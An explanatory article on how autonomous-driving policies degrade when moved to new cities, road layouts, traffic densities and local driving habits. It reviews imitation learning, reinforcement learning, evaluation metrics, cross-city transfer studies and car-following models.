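# How driving policies adapt to new traffic densities, road layouts and regional driving habits

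## Driving policies and what changes from one place to another

A self-driving car's driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor and map data into a planned path or a control action. A policy that drives well in the city where it was trained often drives worse in another, which is one reason robotaxi companies still expand city by city. Road layouts and traffic density differ between cities, and so do drivers' habits of yielding, queuing and cutting in. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem distribution shift, meaning that the situations a policy meets in use, or their consequences, differ from those in training. The source is the place or traffic the policy was trained on, and the target is the new place or traffic it must drive in.

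Driving policies differ in their inputs and outputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, lidar (laser range measurements), radar, the vehicle's own motion, detailed maps and route commands as inputs. Some research policies skip the sensors and start from a ready-made list of nearby vehicles and lane edges, which separates driving errors from perception errors. Early networks produced a steering angle directly. Most current ones produce a trajectory, the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds, and a separate controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can check a trajectory against road edges and other vehicles before the car follows it, which is hard to do with a steering angle alone.

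A policy with parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers in the network) assigns probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ to action $a$ after observation $o$. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* distinguishes an observation, which is partial, from the full state of the world. The missing information matters a good deal in traffic, where an observation can include the positions and speeds of nearby cars but not how patient their drivers are.

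### Learning from recordings and learning by trial

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a question with a known answer and adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of recordings. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to what the human actually did. Nobody has to write down what good driving is, and recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful.

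The weakness appears when the policy controls the car. If it steers slightly wide on a bend, the car ends up where the human drivers seldom were. The next observation is then less familiar, so the next action is likely to be worse and the car drifts further. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists these compounding errors among the structural limits of imitation learning, along with the cost of good demonstrations and the scarcity of dangerous events in them. Moving the policy to a new place adds another limit, because each recording shows one driver's choice among the other drivers of one city. A policy trained to copy recordings from Boston therefore learns Boston's driving habits.

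Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy with a score instead of a recorded answer. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the policy picks an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state according to a transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which covers both the car's motion and how other road users respond. A reward $r_t$ rates the step. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. The return is the sum of rewards over a drive, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

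Policy-gradient methods raise the expected return $J$ by changing $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\Big].$$

Here $A_t$, the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. Training therefore makes actions that came before high returns more likely, which is the intuition Stanford's *Policy Gradients* gives for the formula. The estimate is noisy because a single return is used to judge every action in a drive, so a good lane change can be rated poorly because of a later crash. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO, a widely used variant that reuses each batch of experience for several updates. To keep those updates from damaging the policy, PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability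 to its old one outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error, so a driving policy trained this way has to crash and may need millions of interactions before it drives well. RL for driving is therefore done mostly in simulators, often starting from a policy trained by imitation. The quality of the resulting policy is limited by how accurately the simulator models the road and the people on it.

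### A place as a probability distribution

A city can be described by what a car is likely to meet there, since no one can specify all of it. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues do this by first sampling a piece of map with its traffic direction, then sampling a traffic scenario on that piece, with a number of vehicles, their starting states and their goals. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a more general model, the contextual Markov decision process. Its context stays fixed during a drive and determines how the drive starts, how the world responds to actions, what earns reward and what the policy can observe. Driving in different locations is one of their examples.

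Together the two ideas give a usable definition. A place $P$ is a probability distribution over contexts $(m, s_0, b, k)$, where $m$ is a piece of map, $s_0$ the starting traffic, $b$ the behaviour of the other drivers and $k$ the rules in force. The expected performance of a policy there is

$$J(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}_{(m,s_0,b,k)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,m,s_0,b)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r_k(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

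The inner bracket is the return of a single drive $\tau$ lasting $H$ steps, scored under the local rules. The inner expectation averages over the ways the drive could go for a given policy, road and set of other drivers. The outer expectation averages over all the situations that might arise in that place. The same junction has different distributions at 3 a.m. and at rush hour, so the formula covers a change in traffic density as well as a move to another continent.

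The obvious measure of lost performance is the generalisation gap, $J(\pi, P_{\text{source}}) - J(\pi, P_{\text{target}})$. Kirk and colleagues advise reading it alongside target performance. A policy that drives at random performs badly in both places, so it has almost no gap. The target may also be harder, in which case part of the gap would remain for any policy. A fairer comparison is between the transferred policy and one trained in the target.

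Researchers know a place only through samples. The public dataset nuPlan holds recorded driving from several American cities and Singapore, but its Singapore scenarios all come from one district, one-north. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues fitted density distributions to nuPlan recordings, and the means work out to roughly 0.8 vehicles per kilometre of lane for Boston and 0.45 for Singapore. These figures describe only the recorded scenes, not traffic across either city.

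### Three kinds of shift

When $P$ changes, a policy can fail for quite different reasons.

In a *frequency shift*, familiar situations turn up more or less often, but the right response to each stays the same. Textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) call this covariate shift. It hurts performance because a policy is usually weakest in situations that were rare in its training data. Suppose a policy completes 99% of free-flowing merges and 80% of congested ones. If one merge in twenty is congested, it fails about 2% of the time. In a city where half of merges are congested, the same policy fails more than 10% of the time. In the extreme case, the source data never contained the situation.

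In a *consequence shift*, the same action in the same observed situation has a different result because other drivers respond differently. For example, when a car edges towards a gap in the next lane, the driver behind the gap may slow down in one city but close it in another. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes the same effect for traffic signals, where identical vehicle counts at a junction can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes.

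A *correct-action shift* changes which action is correct for the same observation. On an empty two-way street, a car should drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. If the observation doesn't reveal the driving side, no single function from observations to actions can be correct in both cities, however large the network. Training on more data from the source city only makes the policy more confident in an action that is wrong in the other city.

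The general literature often groups consequence shift and correct-action shift together as "concept shift", because the relation between input and output changes in both. Separating them is useful here because they leave different evidence. A car can detect an unfamiliar reaction by observing traffic for a while, but a turning rule may be written in a legal code and impossible to see on an empty road. The split also follows the mathematics in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where the context can alter the starting states, the transitions and the reward. These correspond closely to frequency, consequence and correct action.

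| What changes | Frequency shift | Consequence shift | Correct-action shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Yes: queues and short gaps become common, or rare | Often: drivers in a packed lane have less room to give way | Seldom directly; the best gap to take changes because the consequences do |
| Road layout | Yes: unfamiliar junctions, curves and lane widths | Sometimes: other cars arrive from new directions | Yes, where a different driving side or priority rule comes with the layout |
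| Driving habits | Yes: more or fewer cut-ins and close followers | Yes, and this is the main effect | Sometimes: local custom settles who goes first |

As the rows show, one change can produce several kinds of shift at once. Switching the driving side changes the correct action, puts oncoming traffic where the policy seldom encountered it, and makes a previously harmless lane position lead to a head-on collision. Consequence shift and correct-action shift are not sharply distinct in such a case, because an RL policy could learn the new side from collisions alone, even if its reward did not include the rule.

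A driving mistake, whatever its cause, adds to the shift by putting the car in a position that was rare in training. Errors then compound as described above, so a small difference between two cities can have a large effect over a whole route.

Zero-shot transfer uses the policy in the target environment without further training or adjustment, so the policy must already be able to handle these changes. Meta-learning aims to train a policy across many driving environments, or tasks, so that it can adapt to a new one with a little data. Domain adaptation aims to make a source-trained model work in the target environment using data from that environment, often without labels showing what the car should have done.

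### Open loop, closed loop and the usual measures

Open-loop evaluation gives a policy recorded observations and compares its planned path with the recorded one, without ever carrying out the plan. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions change what happens next, normally in a simulator. Some benchmarks combine features of both. NAVSIM, for example, uses real recordings and scores a single four-second plan for collisions and progress while every other road user repeats its recorded movements.

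Guan and colleagues give structural reasons why the two methods disagree. An open-loop test examines the policy only in situations a human driver got into, and it penalises a safe path that differs from the human one. Actions also have no consequences in an open-loop test, which is its most serious limitation for a change of place because it cannot expose a consequence shift. Closed-loop tests can expose one, but only if the simulated drivers react as local drivers would. Replayed cars do not react, and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping speed and distance behind the car ahead, react in one stylised way.

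Four measures recur in the research.

*L2 displacement error* is the straight-line distance in metres between the planned position and the recorded one at the same moment, $\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert_2$. Researchers report it at fixed times, as an average over the plan (average displacement error, ADE) or at its last point (final displacement error, FDE). It is easy to compute and repeatable, but it predicts driving quality poorly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no reliable relation between it and closed-loop scores. A network can get a low error by extrapolating the car's present speed and acceleration, without understanding the scene.

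*Collision rate* is the share of test cases in which the vehicle hits something. In an open-loop test, a collision means that the planned path overlaps with the recorded position of another road user, who might in reality have braked. The rate means little alone, because a vehicle can keep it low by not moving.

*Success rate* is the share of drives that reach their goal. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues count a drive as a success if the car comes within a distance $\epsilon$ of the goal at any time up to the limit $H$. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, uses a stricter definition that requires the car to finish the route without any infractions. The same success rate therefore doesn't represent the same performance under both definitions.

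*Realism* is how closely the policy drives like people, defined as the likelihood of recorded human trajectories under the policy's distribution of trajectories. Since nobody can compute that directly for whole drives, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues use the scoring of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated traffic. The policy drives each scenario many times, and the scoring program measures nine features of these runs, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object and distance to the road edge. It then estimates how probable the human driver's recorded values are, given the values from the runs. The score lies between 0 and 1, with collisions and road departures given double weight. Horn use and courtesy gestures affect the score only through how cars move, although in some cities they are a large part of how drivers negotiate. Computing the score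 also requires human recordings from the target city, even when the policy trained without any. Score levels depend on the city, so a higher score in Boston than in Singapore does not show that the policy matches local driving better in Boston.

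## How a new road layout breaks a trained policy

An unfamiliar road layout can cause compounding errors in a policy trained by imitation. Suppose the policy was trained in a city where side streets leave the main road at right angles, and in a new city it reaches a junction whose left exit bends back sharply. It plans a path like the left turns in its training data, and the car ends up half a metre wide of the line a local driver would take. The unusual junction causes only this first error, and later errors occur because the car's own position keeps putting it in situations its training data doesn't cover.

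Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured that first error without leaving the city. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the NAVSIM benchmark lie within 4 metres of a training scene, so a planner can do well at a junction because its training data included other drives through it. To prevent this, they assigned whole districts to either training or testing. They trained each planner on both the new split and the usual one, and compared the two versions on scenes that neither had trained on. NAVSIM's score runs from 0 to 100 and drops to zero if the plan leaves the road. Three planners that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new split. A baseline that receives only the car's own motion, and so cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

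A planner called DiffusionDrive lost the most, dropping 6.9 points at places where a drive in the usual training set had passed in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. Plans that left the road by more than half a metre accounted for almost half of the total loss. Planners trained on the usual split also predicted road surface that no camera could see almost as accurately as the surface in view, which they could do only if they had memorised the layout of those streets.

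Part of the drop in a planner's score in a new city therefore comes from unfamiliar streets. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, two planners lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. On the district split, the same planners had lost 16.1 and 7.7 points at Pittsburgh locations that the usual training set covered. The scenes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that losing the whole city was much worse than losing the streets. The effect may also depend on the test. Poh and colleagues were repeating an experiment by Löwens and colleagues, who had found no drop for another planner on a benchmark that partly re-renders its scenes.

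### How fast errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the later steps can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. Let each step of a drive cost between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. For a policy $\pi$ trained by behaviour cloning on an expert $\pi^*$,

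$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal reason for the square. Suppose that the policy never gets back on track after its first error. An error at the first step has probability $\epsilon$ and spoils all $T$ steps. A first error at the second step has probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ and spoils $T-1$ steps, and so on, which gives

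$$T\epsilon + (T-1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + \dots + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{T-1} \le T^2\epsilon.$$

Nine seconds of driving at ten decisions a second has $T = 90$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the policy would make 0.09 errors on average if no error led to another. The bound is $90^2 \times 0.001 = 8.1$ error steps. The sum is only about 4.0, so the bound is loose. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the 0.09 average but quadruples the bound.

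The bound for Singapore depends on $\epsilon$, the error rate in situations that a good driver meets in Singapore, and a low error rate in Boston doesn't guarantee a low one there. If unfamiliar junctions raise $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.01, separate errors would still average only 0.9 per drive. But a car that never recovers would spend about 31 of its 90 steps in error, and the bound would rise to 81.

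Most driving errors can be at least partly corrected. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that on some problems a policy's extra cost over the expert grows with the square of the number of steps $T$, but it also proves a milder bound. The extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the situations it gets into itself and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. On a wide straight road $u$ is small, because a good driver steers back within a few steps. On a narrow ramp between barriers, $u$ can be as large as the cost of the whole rest of the drive. A new layout can therefore make errors both more frequent and harder to undo.

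Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to get a low error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. The algorithm lets the policy drive, asks an expert for the right action in each of those situations, and retrains the policy on all the answers collected so far. A recorded dataset is not enough for this, because nobody can ask its drivers what they would have done if the car had been half a metre further left. Even with an expert available, such algorithms do no better than behaviour cloning in the worst case, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*.

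Steering and acceleration are continuous quantities, for which the theoretical results are worse. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that no change to the learning procedure can rule out exponential growth of errors in such problems. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that committing to several actions at once slows this growth. Choosing each action from an older observation also slows it. Driving planners that output a path of several seconds do something similar, although they probably lose part of the benefit by replanning before the path is finished. These are all worst-case results, so experiments are needed to measure how much a real planner loses on real streets.

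### From Boston to Singapore and back

Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained planners in one city and tested them in another without adjusting them. They scored three-second plans in open-loop tests on nuScenes, a public dataset of camera recordings from Boston and Singapore. A planner trained in Boston had an average L2 error of 0.60 m and a collision rate of 0.32% in Boston, but 5.86 m and 6.19% in Singapore. The increases were much smaller for a planner trained in Singapore, whose error rose from 0.87 m in Singapore to 1.11 m in Boston and whose collision rate rose from 0.58% to 0.62%.

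The paper attributes the asymmetry to Singapore driving on the left, but the switch of driving side is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why transfer is so much worse in one direction. The timing of the error also suggests another cause. After one second, the Boston planner's path in Singapore was already 3.55 m from the recorded position. A car can hardly move that far sideways in a second, so many of the plans must have had the wrong speed or been paths that no car could follow.

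The size of the loss depends heavily on the planner. The error of SparseDrive, another camera-based planner, rose from 0.61 m in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 m in three Singapore districts, according to *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026).

The planner that Naeinian and colleagues used has an image network, which turns camera pictures into numerical features, and a planning part, which turns those features into a path. The standard image network is a Swin Transformer first trained to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection. The researchers kept the planning part and replaced the image network with others that had learned without labels, through self-supervised pretraining. One method, MAE, hides part of a picture and trains the network to predict the missing pixels. I-JEPA also hides part of the picture,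 but trains the network to predict a more abstract description of the missing region. DINOv2 trains the network to give matching descriptions of different views of the same picture. Features learned in these ways might depend less on the look of one city than features learned for classifying photographs.

Average L2 errors, in metres, for some of the versions:

| Image network and pretraining data | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
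|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, labelled ImageNet | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA (large), ImageNet, trained further with the planner | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.73 | 5.60 |
| I-JEPA (small), nuScenes, wide pictures, kept fixed | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| I-JEPA (small), nuScenes, square pictures, kept fixed | 0.61 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 (small), ImageNet, kept fixed | 1.53 | 3.76 | 3.70 | 3.81 |

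In the best Boston-to-Singapore result, which used I-JEPA pretrained on wide nuScenes images, the error in Singapore fell from 5.86 m to 0.95 m and the collision rate from 6.19% to 0.49%. However, nuScenes contains both cities, and the paper describes no step that removed the target city's images before pretraining. If pretraining included Singapore images, the experiment tested domain adaptation with unlabelled target data rather than strictly zero-shot transfer.

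The benefit is also erratic. Switching from wide to square images raised the error in Singapore from 0.95 m to 4.05 m, but in Boston only the square images worked. None of the versions did well in both directions. The large I-JEPA network did worse from Singapore to Boston than from Boston to Singapore, so neither direction is consistently harder. A large network with no pretraining had errors of 3.64 m in Singapore and 0.68 m in Boston, better than Swin in both directions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much of this variation is chance.

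Naeinian and colleagues summarise each transfer by an error ratio, the error in the new city divided by the error at home. Like the generalisation gap, this ratio can look good only because the planner also drives badly at home. The I-JEPA version with wide pictures has a moderate ratio of 1.40 from Singapore to Boston, but its error is already 2.50 m at home and reaches 3.50 m in Boston. DINOv2 has an almost perfect ratio of 1.03 but an error of 3.81 m. Swin has a worse ratio, 1.28, but less than a third of DINOv2's error. Uncertainty in the home error also makes the ratio uncertain. For the version with the headline ratio of 1.20, the paper's main table gives a home error of 0.79 m, but its supplement gives 1.38 m, which would make the ratio 0.69. The error in Singapore is 0.95 m in both places, so it is the more reliable figure.

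The same researchers tested a different planner, TransFuser, on NAVSIM, which covers four cities. The standard version trained in Boston scored 73.3 there and 41.5 in Singapore. Training in Singapore did not help, as the version trained there scored only 41.0 in the city. The Singapore-trained version scored higher in Las Vegas (57.9) than in Singapore. Singapore supplied under 6 hours of training data, against almost 73 for Las Vegas, and a planner trained on all four cities scored 59.9 in Singapore. In this test, the amount and variety of the data seem to have mattered at least as much as where it came from. Self-supervised pretraining helped less here than on nuScenes, with gains of about 4 points at most according to the paper's summary.

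### What open-loop numbers leave out

The nuScenes tests are open-loop, so the 5.86 m error is for single plans that start from positions a human driver had reached. This figure may understate the danger because it leaves out how errors compound over successive plans, but it may also overstate the danger because a planner in control of a car replans many times a second and could correct a poor start.

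The average also hides the kind of error. A plan that is 4 m too short on an empty road and a plan that is 4 m to the side, in the oncoming lane, have the same L2 error. The collision rate helps only a little. In Singapore, the fixed version of the large I-JEPA network had nearly the same L2 error as Swin, 5.87 m, but its collision rate was 1.76%, compared with 6.19% for Swin. Some researchers measure sideways error separately. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) tested a planner on the nuPlan dataset, leaving out one city at a time, and found an average sideways offset of 8.64 m in Singapore. Additional training on the three American cities reduced it to 5.60 m, although all three drive on the right and Singapore drives on the left. That offset is still more than the width of a lane, and the result is open-loop.

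### Closed-loop driving in five new cities

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests planners by letting them control a simulated car. The study converted drone recordings into 1,182 scenarios for nuPlan's simulator, 180 from San Francisco and the rest from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen and Berlin. The planners were trained or tuned on nuPlan's American and Singaporean data. They receive a map and the positions of other road users, so camera errors don't affect the results. In the main test, the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

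| Planner | Method | Score on familiar cities | Score on new cities | Progress on new cities | Free of at-fault collisions on new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 89.3% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.2 | 89.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 48.7 | 78.9% |
| PLUTO | Imitation with added rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 89.0% |
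| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36.2 | 86.0% |

The five planners scored within ten points of one another in familiar cities. In the new cities, each imitation planner lost more than half its score, while CaRL lost less than a quarter. The recorded human drives scored 90.7 on the new scenarios, so good scores were possible.

The imitation planners failed mostly by not moving. Only 52% to 63% of their drives covered at least a fifth of the human driver's distance, compared with 91% for CaRL. PLUTO avoided collisions about as often as CaRL did. Few plans left the road, but the scoring for this is lenient. Canevaro and colleagues raised the tolerance for leaving the drivable area from 0.3 m to 3 m because the human drives scored only about 65 under the default limits. A benchmark with that tolerance would not penalise the half-metre errors that lowered DiffusionDrive's NAVSIM score so much.

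CaRL may lead because it learned by trial and error. A policy that explores during training gets into bad positions and learns to leave them, which it could not learn from recordings of good driving. But CaRL is also the only RL planner in the comparison, and its reward resembles the benchmark's scoring rules. Its lead shrank when the other cars reacted to it, in simulated traffic that follows the IDM, where PLUTO rose to 63.0 and CaRL scored 70.3. The human recordings scored only 71.6 in that traffic, since a recorded drive cannot adjust to cars that now move differently.

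The scores also do not isolate the effect of road layout, because the new scenarios have far more pedestrians and cyclists and different driving customs. The researchers leave separating these causes to future work. Geographic distance is a poor guide to performance. Diffusion Planner had its worst score in Munich, 21.5, but scored only 36.8 in San Francisco despite training on three other American cities. Practice on the new layout seems to help a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that zero-shot transfer performed far worse than a policy that had practised on the target city's map in simulation.

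A second experiment in *Shift & Drift* tests compounding errors directly by disturbing the car without changing the city. The simulator adds random errors to the commanded acceleration and steering rate. In the harder version, each error lasts about half a second and pushes the car steadily off its line, like a crosswind. At the strongest setting on familiar roads, PlanTF's score fell from 84.3 to 42.7 and Diffusion Planner's from 89.9 to 52.9, while CaRL's fell only from 93.9 to 87.1. Errors that changed independently at every step did less damage, presumably because they partly cancelled out. The imitation planners did badly even though their training had included artificially disturbed positions.

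In Canevaro and colleagues' results, the same drift lowered PlanTF's score by 42 points on familiar roads and 11 on new ones, probably because the planner hardly moves on new roads and its score there is already low. This fits poorly with their description of a new city and a disturbed car as problems that make each other worse.

### What each changed factor costs

Moving between cities changes the buildings, lighting and traffic as well as the road. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) changed such factors one at a time in VISTA, a simulator that turns real camera recordings into scenes a policy can drive through. They trained most of their policies on dry summer days on rural roads with other cars. They counted a drive as a success if the policy drove for 200 steps, just under seven seconds, without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road.

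Moving from rural to urban scenes cut success by 31% on average, as much as moving from day to night. Replacing the cars with animals cut it by 10%, and light rain cut it by 7%. Of these, the urban figure comes closest to measuring the effect of new road layouts, but it also includes the effects of clutter, blocked views and denser surroundings.

Switching to urban scenes and to night together lowered performance by 29%, slightly less than either change alone. One policy's success rate in the city was 60.6% by day and 84.8% by night. Streetlights may help, but VISTA builds its scenes from recordings, so the night drives may have taken place on easier streets. A single percentage for "urban" therefore depends on which urban roads were recorded.

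The choice of image features also affected closed-loop driving. With a small network trained from scratch, average success across all changed conditions was 57.2%. Fixed features from large, general-purpose pretrained image networks raised it to between 84.0% and 88.5%. BLIP-2 scored highest but took more than two seconds per decision, which is far too slow for a moving car. DINO's features gave 84.0% at roughly 40 milliseconds per decision.

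The policy with 60.6% success in the daytime city used BLIP-2 features, so strong features did not remove the problem. Mallak and Maalouf reduced it by making the training data more varied. When they added night-time recordings from rural roads, success in the daytime city rose to 70.1%, although the training data still included no urban recordings. Success in the original conditions fell by less than two points.

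## How traffic density and local driving habits change the right action

Unlike the road layout, traffic reacts to what the car does. When a car joins a motorway from a slip road, the drivers in the nearest lane have already set the size of the gaps, and one of them will decide whether the gap the car picks stays open.

A small calculation shows how habit and density each change the right choice. Let $q$ be the probability that the driver behind the gap makes room. Suppose a completed merge is worth $V_m$, an abandoned attempt $V_a$, and waiting for another gap $V_w$. Merging now is the better choice when

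$$q > \frac{V_w - V_a}{V_m - V_a}.$$

With $V_m = 1$, $V_a = -1$ and $V_w = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.6. The car should go in a city where 80% of drivers make room and wait in one where 40% do. Density mostly changes the value of waiting. In light traffic a bigger gap will come along soon, so waiting might be worth 0.9, and the threshold rises to 0.95. When the lane is packed and the slip road is running out, waiting might be worth −0.4, so the threshold falls to 0.3 and the car should go even where only 40% of drivers make room.

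### How drivers set the gaps

In many simulators the other cars follow the IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. The formula sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing in:

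$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

$v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and $s_0$ is the gap in standing traffic. $a$ is the maximum acceleration, and $b$ is a comfortable braking rate. $T$ is the desired headway, the time in seconds that the driver wants to stay behind the car ahead. The first two terms in the bracket make the car accelerate towards $v_0$. The last term makes it brake when the actual gap is small compared with the desired gap $s^*$.

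In steady traffic nobody accelerates and everybody drives at the same speed, so $dv/dt$ and $\Delta v$ are both zero. Solving for the gap gives

$$s_e(v) = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1 - (v/v_0)^4}}.$$

Take $s_0 = 2$ m, $v_0 = 30$ m/s and cars 5 m long.

| Headway $T$ | Speed | Gap | Cars per km of lane | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 20 m/s | 35.7 m | 25 | about 1,770 |
| 0.8 s | 20 m/s | 20.1 m | 40 | about 2,870 |
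| 1.5 s | 12 m/s | 20.3 m | 40 | about 1,710 |

A policy trained in the traffic of the top row might learn to wait for a 30 m gap, then find gaps of 20 m in a new city. Either the drivers there follow more closely at the same speed, or they have the same habits as before and the road is crowded enough to slow them down. The policy can't distinguish density from habit by the gap alone, and if it keeps waiting for 30 m, it may never merge in either case. Gaps vary, so a large enough one may eventually open, but the car may reach the end of the slip road first.

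In this example, speed is enough to tell the two streams apart, because one moves at 72 km/h and the other at 43. Speed helps less on a real road, because different combinations of $T$ and $v_0$ can produce the same gap at the same speed, and drivers in one lane don't all share the same values.

The reaction to a merge also depends on these values. If a 5 m car drops into the middle of a 20 m gap at matching speed, it leaves about 7.5 m behind it. With $a = 1$ m/s², the IDM makes the new follower brake at about 5 m/s² in the fast stream and 6 m/s² in the slow one, much harder than is comfortable. The follower never closes the gap to block the merge or makes room in advance, because it reacts only to the car directly ahead in its own lane. Simulators add a separate rule, such as the MOBIL model, for when cars change lanes. Because the follower always brakes, a policy trained only among IDM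 cars can learn that pushing in always works.

### Measured differences between places

Naturalistic driving studies record ordinary drivers in instrumented cars over weeks or months. In *Calibrating Car-following Models For Chinese Drivers Using Naturalistic Driving Data*, Zhu, Wang and Tarko (2017) fitted the IDM to 42 drivers on Shanghai's urban expressways and got an average desired headway of 0.84 s. An earlier study of eight drivers near Washington, D.C., found 1.72 s. These figures are close to the 0.8 s and 1.5 s in the example and suggest that a driving policy from Washington would find few acceptable gaps in Shanghai.

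The comparison has limits, and some of the difference in headway may come from the method. The American study took maximum acceleration and comfortable braking directly from its recordings and got almost 6 m/s² for each, while the Shanghai fit gave less than 1 m/s². In a fit, one parameter can make up for another. The fitted IDM also predicted the Shanghai drivers' unseen trips worse than four other models did, with an error of 47%. However, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai*, later ranked the IDM first on the same number of drivers and following periods. They also warned that fitted parameters may not equal values measured on the road.

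*Differences in Freeway Car Following* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2020) directly measured time gaps (the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed) for 54 drivers in Shanghai and 58 in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The median time gap was 1.73 s in Shanghai and 1.53 s in Ann Arbor, so the Ann Arbor drivers followed more closely by this measure. But they also drove much faster, at a median of 110 km/h against 70 km/h in Shanghai. The Shanghai drivers kept the shorter time gaps below 60 km/h and the Ann Arbor drivers did above 100 km/h, so no single figure for Chinese headway would be right at both low and high speeds.

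*Comparison of Car-Following Behavior in Terms of Safety Indicators* (Liu and Selpi, 2020) reports a similar result for China and Sweden. The most common distance to the car ahead was about the same in both countries, but the most common time gap was shorter in Sweden, presumably because the Swedish drivers were moving faster.

Road type matters at least as much as speed. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) compares headways in five datasets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Two German motorway datasets from different locations differ by only 0.05. One of them differs by 0.35 to 0.75 from three American datasets, but the American data come from roads where traffic keeps getting interrupted, and two of the three datasets include automated vehicles. The larger differences mostly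 reflect traffic lights and queues rather than national driving habits.

*Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics* (Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, using ten datasets of motorway and city driving from several countries. Many of the distributions overlapped substantially, but Chinese drivers kept the shortest distances in every kind of scenario. Their time to collision, the time until impact if both cars held their speed, still stayed high at around 16 s, which is possible when the two speeds are nearly equal. An IDM fitted to American data did markedly worse on data from elsewhere, which is direct evidence that simulated traffic tuned in one country represents another country's traffic poorly.

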